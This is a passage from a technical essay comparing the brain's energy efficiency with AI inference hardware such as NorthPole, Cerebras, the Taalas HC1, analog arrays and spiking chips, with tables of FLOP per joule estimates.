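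Cannell replied that the same is true of GPUs. People compare chips by their ratings, even though a rating doesn't show whether a program uses the operations well. He treats the number of synaptic events as a fact about the brain's hardware, and how well the brain uses them as a question about software. That is consistent, but it narrows the claim a good deal, because the brain could be near the limit for performing 10^15 synaptic events on a given power budget and still be far from the limit for thinking.

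### How far the brain is from each limit

The table compares the brain's actual power use of 20 watts with the minimum power each limit allows, assuming 10^15 synaptic events a second and counting each event as one operation.

| Limit | Least power | Brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, one bit erased per event | 3 microwatts | 7 million times as much |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication that erases only its inputs | 51 microwatts | 390,000 times |
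| Cannell's analog formula at 4.7 bits, no wiring | 0.01 W | 1,800 times |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 0.2 W | 94 times |
| CMOS ceiling, 8-bit, squared rule | 0.9 W | 24 times |
| Cannell's analog formula at 8 bits, plus 1 W for wiring | 2 W | 10 times |

Yudkowsky's half a million and Cannell's "order of magnitude or so" appear in different rows of the table. At 10^14 events a second, every multiple grows tenfold except the last, which rises only to 18 because the wiring uses the same energy.

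Gietelink Oldenziel split the reward among Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil (a co-author of the CMOS paper), giving each $150. He judged whether their arguments were new and substantial, and did not rule on who was right. He had initially been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but came to think the tile model was "likely invalid". He still found much of what Cannell says about trade-offs in hardware design sensible.

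## Would a different kind of chip come closer to the brain?

Yes, a different kind of chip can come closer to the brain when it serves one user at a time. The closest existing chip is the HC1 from the Canadian startup Taalas, which has a language model wired into its circuits. By Taalas's figures, it uses about 5 × 10^11 weights per joule for a single user, a ninth of the brain's rate. NVIDIA's Rubin reaches about a 230th of the brain's rate when it has to fetch each weight from memory. The HC1's advantage is much smaller against a GPU that serves hundreds of users at once. Several of the largest claimed savings come from simulations of chips that nobody has built.

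### How a brain differs from a GPU

A brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it, so it avoids the energy a GPU spends fetching weights from HBM.

A synapse also does almost nothing until a spike arrives, while a GPU's matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers on every clock cycle. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper from a National Science Foundation workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) contrast the brain's sparse, event-driven and local computation with the "dense synchronous digital GPU computation" behind nearly all of today's AI.

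Finally, the brain mixes digital and analog signals. A spike is all-or-nothing, like a bit, so it can travel a long way without fading. At the synapse it becomes a current of variable size, and a dendrite adds up thousands of these currents simply because they flow into the same cell.

### Keeping every weight on the chip

The most direct way to copy the brain's layout is to put the weights beside the multipliers, in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. IBM's research chip NorthPole has 256 cores with 0.75 MB of memory each. Language models don't fit on one chip, so IBM spreads the layers over many chips and passes only each layer's output from one chip to the next.

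In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024), Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model, mostly in 4-bit integers, on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users, or 42 tokens per joule. At 6 billion FLOPs per token, that is 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/J, a slight underestimate because it leaves out the arithmetic on the prompts. On a coding test, the 4-bit model scored 29.2%, against 30.0% for the FP16 original.

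NorthPole's lead over GPUs depends mostly on how many users the GPU serves:

| GPU and load | NorthPole's lead in tokens per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, one user | 73× |
| H100, 16 users | 8.8× |
| L4 (a low-power GPU), 64 users | 2.2× |

The comparison favours NorthPole by using the GPUs' rated power, since H100s draw only 34% to 60% of that while generating answers. The GPUs also ran with 16-bit activations. But NorthPole is made on an old 12 nm process, while the two GPUs in the table use 4 and 5 nm ones.

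Counting the rest of the machine raises NorthPole's power draw from 42 to 104 watts per card. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 cards that draws 30 kilowatts. The rack can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Each copy serves 28 users, who each get a token every 2.8 milliseconds. That makes 30,000 tokens a second, or about one joule per token. An NVIDIA B200 with 512 users took 0.15 joules per token on a model four times as large, though that figure counts only the GPU. NorthPole's users get their answers much faster, but each token takes more energy.

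NorthPole's main drawback is its small memory. DeBole and colleagues have worked out how to fit a 120-billion-parameter model onto the chips, but it would take 440 cards in two racks.

Groq's chips have the same problem. The generation that Golden and colleagues studied has 0.23 GB of memory. They calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the chip, with Groq at the high end. In their model of that workload, Groq was among the best choices for generating answers when they ignored the overhead of communication between chips, but not when they included it.

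NVIDIA now offers a rack of 256 newer Groq chips, each with 500 MB of memory, to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. The rack's speed has been measured, but its power use has not been published, so there is no FLOP/J figure for it.

Cerebras avoids much of the traffic between chips by making one processor out of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. Golden and colleagues find that, at rated peak, its CS-3 uses 54% as much power as the H100s needed to match its speed. That implies about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/J, though the CS-3 and H100 ratings may be for different number formats.

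In measurements on the small model Llama 3.1 8B with a small batch, the CS-3 took 23% as long per token as an H100. But it draws about 24 kilowatts whether it is busy or waiting for memory, so it used roughly eight times as much energy per token as an H100 at its full 700 watts. The wafer does better on larger models, which would otherwise need many GPUs.

A simulation gives a rough idea of how much energy on-chip memory could save. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) laid out an FP8 multiply-accumulate (MAC) circuit at 5 nm and simulated every gate. Each MAC took 246 femtojoules, which is 8.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J for the arithmetic alone. They then measured an NVIDIA B300 running the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B. The chip used 1,120 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone with one user and 391 times as much with sixteen.

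Their company, Exstill, has designed a chip that would hold the whole model and one long conversation in its own memory. They estimate that it would use 3.4 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone, which works out to 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. The chip can load new weights, but only for models with the same architecture. Exstill hasn't made it yet, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that better GPU software would halve the chip's advantage over GPUs.

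### Building the weights into the circuit

A fixed-weight chip goes further by making the weights part of the wiring. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 keeps its weights in read-only memory set during manufacture, and a single transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it. The chip stores the conversation in ordinary SRAM.

Taalas reports over 17,000 tokens per second for one user on Llama 3.1 8B. Ten cards share a 2.5-kilowatt server, so each accounts for 250 watts:

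17,000 tokens/s ÷ 250 W = 68 tokens per joule

68 × 16 billion FLOPs = 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J

This figure is a minimum, since a card may be able to serve several users at once and Taalas hasn't published how many. It is about 260 times the result for eight H100s serving a single user, and 2.6 times the B200's best result with 512 users.

The HC1 comes even closer to the brain if we count weights used instead of FLOPs. It uses 5.4 × 10^11 weights per joule. A brain with 10^14 synapses is about 9 times as efficient if each synapse receives one spike a second, and about 1.5 times as efficient at Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second.

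But the HC1 holds only 8 billion weights, so giving each of 10^14 synapses its own weight would take 12,500 chips. At one spike per synapse per second, each chip would be busy for less than a ten-thousandth of the time. If the chips idled at 20% of their full power, as GPUs do, together they would draw 625 kilowatts.

The HC1's low precision also reduces the quality of its output. Its parameters have 3 and 6 bits, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes as aggressive quantization. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are competitors of Taalas, had its public service continue the openings of documents and compared its word choices with those of the 16-bit model and 35 compressed versions of it. They estimate that its predictions are 14.6% worse in bits per byte of text, which is about the level of a good 1.7-billion-parameter model. A model that small would need about a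 fifth of the arithmetic, so much of the HC1's FLOP/J goes into making up for its coarse weights.

Changing the model means making a new chip, which Taalas expects to take about two months. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy the company and combine its technology with AMD's GPUs. DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* reports that the purchase is complete.

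The other fixed-weight designs have been modeled but not built. Li (2025) claims in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* that such a chip would use 4.05 picojoules per operation against a GPU's 201, a 50-fold saving. Of the GPU's 201 picojoules, 160 go to fetching an 8-bit weight that is used only once. If 64 users shared each fetch, the saving would fall to about 11-fold.

The gain disappears when the whole system is counted. Li's chip leaves the attention calculations to an ordinary processor, which limits the system to 10 to 20 tokens per second at 7 to 12 watts. That is 0.35 to 1.2 joules per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, more energy per token than the B200 used for a model over four times as large. Li estimates a 10- to 15-fold gain for the whole system by comparing those watts with a GPU's 200 to 300, without allowing for the GPU's much higher speed. The only hardware test was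 on a reprogrammable chip, where fixing the weights cut the logic needed by a factor of 1.81.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce the number of multiplications. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so many of a neuron's 2,880 inputs share the same weight. Since ax + ay = a(x + y), the chip can wire all the inputs with the same weight to one place, add them up and multiply once. Each neuron then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

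Liu and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips could run gpt-oss-120b at 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times an H100's efficiency. That implies 29 joules per token for the H100, which is typical of a GPU serving one user. The model uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so 36 tokens per joule is about 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP/J, slightly below the B200's best. The first set of chips would cost an estimated $184 million to develop, and each new version of the weights would cost another $44 million.

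*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate. It puts the energy needed to read a bit at 0.5 picojoules from on-chip read-only memory and 20 picojoules from external memory. Its hypothetical 3 nm chip would run Llama 3.1 8B at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/J, a figure that comes from an analytical model without a circuit layout.

| Design | Evidence | Model and precision | FLOP/J | Brain's lead, middle estimate |
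|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 512 users, GPU only | Measured | 32 billion, BF16 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 120× |
| NorthPole, cards only | Measured | 3 billion, 4-bit | 2.5 × 10^11 | 200× |
| NorthPole, whole rack | Measured | 8 billion, 4-bit weights | 1.6 × 10^10 | 3,100× |
| HC1, share of server | Maker's figures | 8 billion, 3- and 6-bit | 1.1 × 10^12 | 46× |
| Exstill design | Simulated | 1.7 billion, FP8 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 21× |
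| Liu and colleagues | Simulated | 120 billion, FP4 | 3.7 × 10^11 | 140× |
| Li, with host processor | Modelled | 7 billion, 4-bit weights | 1.2 to 4.0 × 10^10 | 1,200× to 4,300× |

### Analog arrays

An analog array stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell where two wires cross. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on the shared wire. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the column carries 2 + 3 = 5 microamps, which is the dot product. The chip computes the whole sum in one step without moving any weights.

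The main difficulty is in the circuits around the array, where converters turn digital inputs into voltages and the output current back into a number. This conversion can take more energy than the multiplication. The cells also drift and vary, and each extra bit of precision requires about four times as much energy.

In 2023 IBM researchers reported a 14 nm analog chip with 35 million memory cells that sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, a little below Rubin's 4-bit peak. They ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights on five of these chips, with nearly the same accuracy as in software. That network is less than a hundredth the size of the language model in the HC1, and the 12.4 trillion figure excludes the energy used by the digital processors that a complete system would need between layers.

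Future cells may do much better. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation and places a proposed analog cell, made of two transistors and a capacitor, within that range. If each operation is a MAC (two FLOPs), the range is 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, which includes the middle estimate for the brain. But this range is for a single cell, and reaching it requires transistors designed for smooth response and slow leakage instead of clean switching.

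Analog computing has had optimistic forecasts before. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, described a single transistor that stores a weight, computes with it and adjusts it as the network learns. They expected analog circuits at 10 nm to be able to match the brain's efficiency, which they put eight to nine orders of magnitude above the limit for digital chips. That gap doesn't fit Carlsmith's range. Even with his high estimate for the brain, a gap of 10^8 would limit digital chips to 5 × 10^7 FLOP/J, thousands of times less than the M1 Ultra achieves.

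### Spiking chips

Spiking chips, often called neuromorphic, imitate the brain by computing only when a signal arrives. The best-known is Intel's Loihi 2, which is an ordinary digital chip. Each core stores a group of neurons and their weights. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short message to the cores that hold its synapses, and those cores add the matching weights to the receiving neurons' running totals.

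The energy saved depends on how many neurons fire. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million MACs on a GPU. If 5% of the inputs fire, a spiking chip performs 50,000 additions. But each spike requires its own message and memory reads, so each operation may use more energy than one in a matrix unit. If it uses four times as much, the spiking chip saves energy only when fewer than a quarter of the inputs fire.

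Li cites 0.1 to 1 picojoule per operation for the original Loihi and for TrueNorth, an earlier IBM chip. This is within the brain's range of 0.02 to 2 picojoules per synaptic event, but the brain's range includes all its overheads and the chips' figures probably don't.

Intel's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and is rated at up to 20 petaops in 8-bit arithmetic and a maximum of 2,600 watts, or 7.7 × 10^12 operations per joule. Intel also advertises 15 × 10^12 operations per joule for a test network with nine tenths of its connections removed, a figure closer to a GPU's sparse rating than to its dense one.

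Language models are a poor match for these chips because most of their activations aren't zero. In 2025, researchers adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Loihi 2 by redesigning it to avoid matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it used half the energy of a conventional model on a small GPU and ran at up to three times the speed. That is a modest gain, and the model is about a twentieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

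Mamaluy and colleagues explain why larger gains are unlikely. Digital spiking chips use the same transistors as GPUs and have the same physical limits, so they can save energy only by doing fewer operations and moving less data. The savings depend on the workload, and the chips' throughput is low.

### Reversible logic

Reversible computing is the only route past the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing bits. The circuit charges its wires gradually and then draws most of the charge back into the power supply. Taking twice as long roughly halves the energy lost, so the chip has to run slowly, and it needs extra transistors to undo each step. The startup Vaire Computing has built test circuits that recover part of their energy, but a reversible processor that could run a language model is still a long way off. Present chips use far too much energy for the Landauer limit to be what holds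 them back. Mamaluy and colleagues put one switch of a leading transistor at 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules), which is over 10,000 times the limit and about a hundred times the 0.4 attojoules they consider the practical minimum for reliable ordinary logic.

### Which of these count as current architectures?

A reasonable test of a design is whether it uses today's digital transistors, runs today's models without redesigning them, and can load a new model as software.

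NorthPole, Groq and Cerebras pass. They do the same matrix arithmetic as a GPU and differ mainly in where they keep the weights. Customers can already use Groq's and Cerebras's machines. The Exstill design nearly passes, since its weights can change but its model architecture can't.

Fixed-weight chips fall short only in that they can't load new models. An existing factory made the HC1, so these chips are better described as a new architecture built with current technology. Digital spiking chips also use current technology, but they need different models to save much energy. Analog arrays and reversible logic are further from current technology. They need different circuits or devices, so the CMOS ceiling doesn't apply to them.
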